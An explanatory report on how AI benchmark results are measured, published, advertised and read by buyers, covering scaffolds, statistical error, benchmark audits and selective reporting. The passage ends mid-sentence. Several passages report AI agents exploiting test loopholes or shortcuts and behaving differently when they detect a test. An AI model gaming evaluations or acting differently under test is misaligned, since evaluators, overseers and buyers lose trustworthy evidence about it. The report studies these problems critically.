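# How AI capability claims change between laboratory tests, marketing and purchasing decisions

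## From a test result to a buyer's belief: the steps and the people involved

A capability claim is any statement to others about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or how well it does it. Many claims start as test results. A company that trains a model sets it a series of tasks and counts the correct answers. The figure then passes through published reports and sales material to an organisation deciding whether to buy a product. The people who handle the figure write for different readers and have different incentives, and its meaning often changes. A buyer can believe something about a product that no test supports, or turn down a good product because of a poor or outdated test.

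### The four steps

The first step is measurement, which the developer (the organisation that trains the model) usually carries out. The standard tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, so testers often add a scaffold, which is the software around the model, such as tools, prompts and rules for retrying after a failure. Adding a calculator, for example, can raise a model's mathematics score.

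This work produces a record of the tasks, the settings and the individual answers. A high score also helps the researchers' careers. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. One interviewee, who leads an AI research team, said that a paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published.

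Next the developer publishes a selection of its results, usually in a model card or a system card. A model card is released with the model and states its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document of the same kind that also covers safeguards and the system around the model. Most figures in these documents are first-party results, meaning that the developer or seller of the system reported them. Developers have a clear commercial motive to publish these figures. Hardy and colleagues describe developers broadcasting their scores as signs of quality in a crowded market.

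The vendor, the organisation that sells a product built on the model, does the advertising. It may be the developer or a separate company that pays to use the model. It produces web pages, demonstrations, sales presentations and answers to buyers' questionnaires. *AI Washing* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, lists what a vendor can gain from phrases like "AI-powered": a higher company valuation, more customers, and an edge over rivals when the company itself is for sale. Smaller vendors may just want attention. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a 23-question form that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to complete. One vendor told them it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on the answers. Yet most of the vendors they interviewed also supported stricter evaluation, often because it would set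 good products apart and prevent sales to customers the product didn't suit.

AI-washing is making false or unsupported statements that a product uses AI, or about what its AI can do. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* compares the practice to greenwashing, the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. Regulators now regularly take action against AI-washing, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts more than a dozen cases that the US Federal Trade Commission began in the previous year. But a buyer can also form a false belief from statements that are all true.

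The last step is the purchase, usually made by the deployer, the organisation that puts the product to use. Its staff write a business case or a tender evaluation, and then a contract. They have their own reasons to read a claim favourably, because projected savings make a purchase easier to approve and make the people who proposed it look right. After the purchase the incentive reverses, since the deployer has to deal with the product's errors.

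The European Union's AI Act divides the roles of these parties a little differently. Its definitions, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, use "provider" both for a company that develops a system or model and for one that has it developed and sells it under its own name. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" partly by the provider's promotional and sales statements, so whoever writes the advertisements helps determine the product's purpose in law.

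### Capability, reliability and an invented product

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, often its best ones. Reliability is how consistently the system does a task correctly under the conditions of actual use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that no capability score can stand in for a statement about reliability, because reliability depends on who is using the system and for what. Zhao borrows a formula from safety engineering. In its simplest form, the probability that a system fails on its next request is

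Σ P(x) · F(x),

where P(x) is the probability that request x comes up in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that request and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over all possible requests. F belongs to the system, but P belongs to the user.

Suppose law offices can buy an assistant that answers questions about a contract by pointing to the relevant clause, such as the one that limits the supplier's liability. It picks the wrong clause for 10% of questions about confidentiality agreements and 40% of questions about leases. An office where 90% of questions concern confidentiality agreements and the rest concern leases will see it fail 13% of the time (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%). An office with the opposite mix will see it fail 37% of the time, so a single published score cannot be right for both.

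Counting a system's faults also does not establish how often it will fail in use. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Many benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult tasks, which are good for exposing weaknesses but give little idea of how often a particular user will encounter them.

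### Three ways a claim goes wrong

The table follows one result for the invented assistant through all four steps.

| Step | Document | Wording of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Developer's test record | March version of the model. 500 English commercial contracts, one question each. Four attempts per question, correct if any attempt finds the right clause. 460 correct. |
| Publishing | System card | 92% on finding contract clauses (four attempts) |
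| Advertising | Vendor's website | Reviews contracts with 92% accuracy |
| Buying | Law office's business case | Will do 92% of a junior lawyer's contract review |

The vendor's website leaves out the system card's condition that the system had four attempts at each contract. If all the contracts were equally hard, a system with only a 47% chance of success on each attempt would still score 92% over four, because 1 − 0.53⁴ is about 0.92. If the system instead always solved the same 460 contracts and never the other 40, it would also score 92% on a single attempt. The true single-attempt rate lies somewhere in that range, but only readers of the system card would know to ask where. The developer also had an answer key for picking out the correct attempt, and the law office doesn't.

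Real claims often lose more detail than this. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 reported no performance results. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test cases.

The claim has also become broader. The developer tested only whether the system could find a clause in answer to a question. Reviewing a contract also includes noticing that a clause is missing, judging whether a term is bad for the client and deciding what to ask for instead. The business case goes further by treating the share of test questions answered correctly as the share of a person's job that the system can do.

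A wider claim may be true, but it needs more evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the general rule that the more abstract and complex the conclusion drawn from a score, the stronger the supporting evidence has to be. This rule seems to matter in practice. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. These cases show that such failures occur in quite different fields, but they cannot show how common the failures are.

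The third error does not appear in the table, because the product's name never changed. Suppose that by September the vendor has moved the assistant to a smaller and cheaper model, with a scaffold that passes along only the first 30 pages of each contract. The March result now describes a system that the law office cannot buy. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats a model, the same model connected to a database, a complete application and a document that a lawyer has checked as four different objects, each of which needs its own evidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely used language model that runs on users' own devices, similarly recommends that auditors test the configuration people can actually deploy as well as the one in the benchmark results. If the vendor had instead moved to a better model, the March score would understate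 what the product can do.

Reynolds suggests catching all of these errors by writing down five things for both the test and the intended use: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Missing test settings show up under conditions, a widened meaning under population or outcome, and a replaced model under object or period. Wherever the two lists differ, someone should give the buyer further evidence.

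Two sound results can lead to a false conclusion when combined. In a hypothetical case of Reynolds's, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant texts, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't establish that the checked memos will be correct, because neither study tested for omissions. If the tool overlooks a decisive court case in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't search for missing cases themselves, a fifth of the final memos are defective, even though both figures are true.

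A subtler version of the problem can arise even when the two studies cover the same systems and requests. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average but miss many of those made by the highest-scoring systems, because those mistakes are harder to spot. A buyer who applied the 90% figure to the top-ranked product would then expect reviewers to catch more of its errors than they do.

No one in the chain can easily notice all this. The developer knows which version it tested, with what prompts and on which tasks, and the law office knows what its lawyers ask and how carefully they check the answers. Reynolds concludes that neither can validate the whole chain alone. The deployer needs to be told when the model or its surroundings change, and the developer needs reports of failures that its own tests missed.

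### Why accuracy is the standard

A buyer's belief about a product should match how the product performs on the buyer's own tasks. Heavily discounting every claim would protect buyers from exaggeration, but it would also make them miss out on products that work.

Overstated claims lead people to rely on a system where they should not. Bengio and colleagues warn of over-reliance, in which users trust wrong answers because the system presents them fluently and confidently. Experience may not correct the mistake. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites research in which users who could not see a model's uncertainty consistently overestimated its accuracy, and did not adjust their trust even when it made errors. In the audit of the on-device model, confident wrong answers looked just like confident right ones. A law office that overestimates its assistant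 at first may keep doing so for a long time.

Understating a system's capability does harm earlier than overstating it. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks more often to rule models out than to rule them in. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. A flawed test that makes a system look weak may well prevent its adoption, and the mistake is hard to discover because a product nobody uses builds no track record that could show the test was wrong.

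A test result can mislead simply because it is old. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went from reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to completing some that take about half an hour. A buyer relying on year-old figures at the start of 2026 would have underestimated the length of task agents could complete roughly threefold. The same report lists outdated tests and contamination among the reasons evaluations do not reliably reflect performance in real settings. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, instead makes the model look more capable than it is.

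Too little trust can make a product less useful even after an organisation has bought it. Reynolds cites research in which a more accurate system led to worse joint results because the people working with it relied on it too much or too little. Staff who think an assistant is useless will redo its work or ignore its correct warnings.

For the law office that mostly handles confidentiality agreements, an accurate belief might be that the September version finds the right clause on the first attempt for about 87% of its questions and does much worse on leases. The office could then use the assistant for a first pass over confidentiality agreements, have a lawyer check the results, and not use it for leases. If the office believed the website's 92%, it might use the assistant for leases as well. If it had decided that AI cannot read contracts, it would do all the work by hand.

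## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark score depends on the model and on the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts, computing budget and grader (the program or person that marks the answers) used in the test. Changing any of these test conditions can change the score, even when the model stays the same. Yet people usually quote the score as a fact about the model alone.

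Much of the best evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from the public records of 12 open-source software projects. For each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the fault is fixed, and others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

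### The conditions behind a score

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a long page listing the conditions for one version of this test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on other companies' models, uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run dependably on its machines. Its scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then sees the result and how much of its budget remains. The budget is 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), plus 20 million for text the model has already read once. The model has no internet access. Epoch AI also warns it in the prompt not to alter the tests, because a model that renames something while tidying the code can fail even if its repair is sound.

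In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together and reran key models. The models' scores rose significantly without any retraining. Leaving out 16 tasks matters less, since Epoch AI calculates that this can shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably by far less.

The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds. Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. Both scores are correct. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made a difference for another of the models. With the scaffold unchanged, DeepSWE-preview solved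 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Hardware may also affect coding results, so the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, documents its machines in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Some grading rules also have little to do with ability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks, counts a failed connection to the model as a failed attempt. That is reasonable for measuring whether the work got done, but it means connection problems can lower a good model's score.

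A buyer will use the model with a different prompt, scaffold and budget, and public reports often omit the ones behind the score.

### How precise a score is

Even with every condition fixed, a score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If a model solves a fraction p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a benchmark score is roughly how far the score typically lies from what the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence range of about plus or minus 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 50 tasks and the same score, the range would be plus or minus 11 points.

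Comparisons between models are even less certain. If two models each score 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a range of about plus or minus 5 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows this range, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The formula also assumes the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. It accounts only for chance, so the range can be narrow even when many mistakes in the answer key make the score wrong.

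Chance affects a benchmark score through the model's behaviour as well as through the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness. If a developer runs each model once and reports a gain of 2 or 3 points, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

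Repeating the runs reduces only part of the uncertainty in a score. For Devstral-2, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, while ten runs on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Squaring these figures to compare variances shows that about a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs. The rest comes from which 500 tasks are in the benchmark, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

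### Succeeding once, at least once and every time

When a model may try a task more than once, testers can count success in different ways. Let p be the probability of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

which researchers call pass@k. The probability that all k attempts succeed is

p^k,

which they write as pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance on each attempt has a 0.9^8 chance of succeeding eight times out of eight, which is about 0.43. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight is above 99.99999%. The appropriate figure depends on how the buyer will use the product. If a cheap check can pick out the correct attempt, retries are worth having and pass@k is informative. A company whose agent handles refunds with nobody watching wants the agent to get the same request right for every customer,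 which is closer to pass^k.

Attempts are independent when the result of one does not change the odds of success on the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual calculations hold only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent cancels the wrong booking on its first attempt, for example, the second attempt starts from a different situation.

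The simple formulas also fail when some tasks are harder than others, because they use one average p for every task. If the contract assistant in the earlier example always solves the same 460 of its 500 contracts and always fails the other 40, it scores 92% whether it needs one success in eight attempts or eight. Most real agents lie somewhere between this case and the fully independent one. For any mixture of easy and hard tasks, the true pass^k is at least as high as the simple formula predicts, and the true pass@k is at most as high.

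The effect is large in Bjarnason and colleagues' data. The table compares the rates they measured over five attempts with the rates the simple formulas predict from the single-attempt score.

| Model and scaffold | One attempt | At least one of five, predicted | At least one of five, measured | All five, predicted | All five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, minimal scaffold | 63.5% | 99.4% | 76.2% | 10.3% | 49.1% |
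| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 87.9% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |

A buyer who knew only the 63.5% and applied the formulas would expect far too much from retries and far too little consistency.

Careful testers avoid the problem by calculating a score for each task and then averaging the scores. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, its score is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. This equals C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 2, the score is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, but this shortcut overestimates, on average, the chance that both attempts succeed.

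Counting successes differently can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks (76%) at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 (68%) at least once and six (24%) all eight times. With so few tasks, Gemini's 8-point lead on the first count could easily be chance. A bank would have good reason to prefer the Claude model because it completed some tasks every time.

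Clustered failures have one advantage for a deployer, who may be able to learn where they occur. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts at each task. In one category, 11 of the agents failed every task at least once, and the failures kept recurring when the agents retried the same tasks. An organisation that can recognise such tasks in advance can give them to people, as the law office in the earlier example could with its leases.

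### Reliability measured apart from capability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper measures whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with changes in its surroundings, can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails. It evaluates 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task.

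Their measure of consistent outcomes separates reliability from accuracy. For each task they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score, and an agent that starts to solve tasks it used to fail may score lower for a while.

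The researchers also rewrote each instruction in five equivalent ways, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. Most models coped well with tool failures and altered formats, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. That is a worrying weakness in a product for the public.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average accuracy. On GAIA, however, their confidence did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which deployers need to decide which outputs to check.

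Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold might produce different results. The overall score also depends on how they chose to weight its parts. The newest models in their sample, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Whatever the model, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work but an unacceptable replacement for that person.

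### Two audits of SWE-bench

Every calculation so far assumes that the grader marks correctly. The original SWE-bench of 2023 often marked incorrectly because its task descriptions were vague and its tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each task. It published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon quoted their scores on it at almost every major release.

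By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, going only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examined whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

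In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

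The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. If those 82 tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to it. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so its audit was good at finding tests that were too strict. The audit would have missed most tests that were lax enough to accept bad repairs, because they would mostly be among the other 362 tasks.

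The audit also found contamination, which raises scores rather than lowering them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a detail that the task description did not require but that appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. It did not estimate how many points of any model's score came from memory, so readers cannot subtract the effect.

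OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks from Scale AI. The same search for contamination had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution from memory.

The best models' score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and published the result on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated each one and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken,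 or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its advice to use it, less than five months after giving that advice.

Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro lower scores. These include overly strict tests, requirements missing from the description, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little raise scores, because an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%.

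The reported scores suggest that both kinds of error are present. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. A model with 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps through lax tests, lucky guesses at hidden requirements, or knowledge of the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low. The rise from 23.3% is too large for lax tests alone to explain, but it is unclear how much of it came from better programming.

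In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) draws the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" from this history. Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on the tasks that remain after the faulty ones are removed. The second score would be especially useful to a buyer, because a lead that disappears on the remaining tasks probably came from the faulty ones.

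### Passing the tests and getting a change accepted

A repair can pass well-made tests and still be something no programmer would want. An experiment published in March 2026 measured this gap for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and either accepted each one or asked for more work. Nobody told them who had written each change.

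Maintainers disagree with one another, so the researchers needed a baseline. They mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke something else or did not fix the fault. The researchers also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. They got about 50 minutes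 using the automated grader and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions, but they consider the exact lengths unreliable.

The researchers do not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one try and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The setting was also somewhat artificial because the faults were old, the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. All the AI-written changes came from one scaffold.

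The main calculation also assumed that a maintainer would reject anything that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, the tests had rejected an acceptable change in only one. OpenAI found many overly strict tests, but it had deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the 27 tasks were not a random sample either, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If strict tests rejected more acceptable changes than the check suggests, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

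The experiment tested models that are now old: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three generations of Claude Sonnet up to Sonnet 4.5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Over that period, automated scores rose almost 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise and shrinks when only the leading model at each date counts. The experiment therefore gives little basis for estimating the gap between the two for a model on sale in December 2026. It does show that the share of tests passed was a poor estimate of the share of work a project would accept.

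### Faults in other benchmarks

Other benchmarks may be no better than SWE-bench, which has been examined unusually closely. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, test environments missing something the task required, and graders that marked answers incorrectly. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable or its grading invalid, in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but around 42% in both medicine and AI safety, where answers are often harder to mark.

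These percentages are rough, because the auditing agent makes mistakes too. The researchers compared its findings on two scientific benchmarks with lists of faults that other people had compiled. By a strict standard, 50% of its findings on one benchmark and 41% on the other matched a listed fault. Some of the rest may be real faults missing from the lists. On a third benchmark, the agent found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had independently decided to fix.

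Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. It also changed the models' ranking. This suggests that faulty tasks lower scores more than they raise them, at least on these two benchmarks. But an auditor that mistook difficult tasks for broken ones would produce the same pattern, so cleaned scores also need checking.

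Shortcuts, by contrast, can inflate scores. An agent with access to files, tools and the internet can sometimes earn credit without doing the work the test is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks and found that shortcuts had inflated some scores. It defines the inflation as the score obtained with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. It calls a score misleading only if there is evidence that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader rewarded the result. Suspicious behaviour alone is not enough, since an agent may open a file it shouldn't have and gain nothing from it.

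Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, and more often distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score may not predict how it will perform for a customer, even when the tasks and the grader are sound.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a system look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. The agents also looked better at judging their own work on the sound tasks. When a correct, confident answer is marked wrong because of an error in the key, the agent appears both less accurate and overconfident.

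As models improve, a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key is more likely to come from an error in the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex scaffold, got 49 of them right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The agent's answers were right in all of those cases once the errors were corrected.

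Because this check starts from disagreements, it can miss mistakes that the agent and the answer key share. That is unlikely to matter much here, since the answers are hard-to-guess numbers and two independent errors would rarely agree. The one remaining failure was a problem that asked for an equation to match a curve in a picture. No other agent solved it, and the researchers acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

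The score of 49 out of 50 comes from a single run with web search. Without search, the same agent solved 46. The usual standard error is unreliable so close to 100%, so the Wilson interval, which suits extreme scores better, is used here and gives a 95% range of about 90% to 99.6%. Another agent, Claude Opus 5.5, lost a point because it repeatedly reached the output limit on one problem when it had web search, though it solved the same problem without search.

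Chandra and colleagues noticed that their pass rates were higher than those on some other physics benchmarks, although their problems looked harder on average. They cite recent work suggesting that faulty marking in other benchmarks may partly explain this. A buyer who relied on those benchmarks could have ruled out a system that was capable of the work.

### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

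A score can be precise and correctly marked but measure the wrong ability. Chandra and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a well-defined calculation. Physicists also have to build theories, choose questions worth asking and turn them into calculations, and the researchers say that in their experience current agents still need human guidance for this. Reading the 98% as the share of a physicist's research that agents can do would repeat the mistake in the law office's business case.

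Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. One way to check it, taken from psychology, is to compare how different tests rank the same people. Tests of the same ability should give similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of them for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety.

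The capability benchmarks barely passed. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did. This may mean that the names on the tests don't correspond to separate abilities. It may also result from comparing very unequal models, since the openly available ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores on different abilities can rise together across such a wide range, as height and vocabulary do among children aged 4 to 12. Either way, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of strength in reasoning specifically.

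Safety benchmarks that shared a name, by contrast, often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because their makers understood the name differently. In some cases, tests with the same style of question or scoring agreed better than tests of the same concept. A buyer who asks for "a safety score" could therefore get very different results depending on which test the vendor picked.

The clearest mismatch involved BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. An employer choosing software to screen job applicants could mistake that figure for evidence of fairness, when it mostly reflects how well the model reasons.

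## How developers choose which results to publish

Even a score from a sound test can mislead readers if it is the best of many that the developer obtained. Near the end of training, a developer usually has several versions of a model, which differ in their settings or final training. Its staff run these versions on many benchmarks, sometimes with more than one prompt or scaffold, then choose one to release and decide which of its results to put in the announcement and the model card. Readers seldom learn how many other results there were. Each decision may be reasonable, since a company has to release some version and can't publish every figure, but each also makes lucky results more likely to reach the public than unlucky ones.

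### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants, all with the same true score μ. Each measured score is μ plus an error, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The highest score lies below μ + zs only if all N scores do. This has probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. On average, the highest score is therefore

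μ + c_N · s, where c_N = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

and φ is the normal density. The multiplier c_N is zero for a single variant, about 1.5 for 10 variants and about 2 for 27. Since the variants are equally good, the whole excess is luck.

Converting this into points requires a value for s. In the earlier example of a 500-task test and a true score of 80%, the standard error was 1.8 points. Part of that error comes from the choice of tasks, and variants given the same test share that part. If the variants also have the same strengths, their scores differ only because of variation between runs, which was 1.1 points for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified. Real variants differ somewhat in their strengths, so a realistic s is probably between 1.1 and 1.8 points.

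| Variants tested | Multiplier | Average excess if s = 1.1 points | Average excess if s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A developer that published the best of 27 scores would overstate its model's performance by 2 to 4 points on average, even if it measured every score correctly.

Variants usually differ in quality too, so choosing the highest score tends to select for both quality and luck. If the true scores vary with standard deviation t, the highest measured score exceeds the average variant's true score by c_N · √(s² + t²), and a share s²/(s² + t²) of that excess is luck. When s and t are equal, half of the excess reflects a better model. The developer can remove the luck by testing the chosen variant again on fresh tasks and publishing only the second score.

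Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and the score differences vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the developer publishes only its five most favourable comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 3 points on average.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank players in games. Each model has a strength π, and model i beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the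 time.

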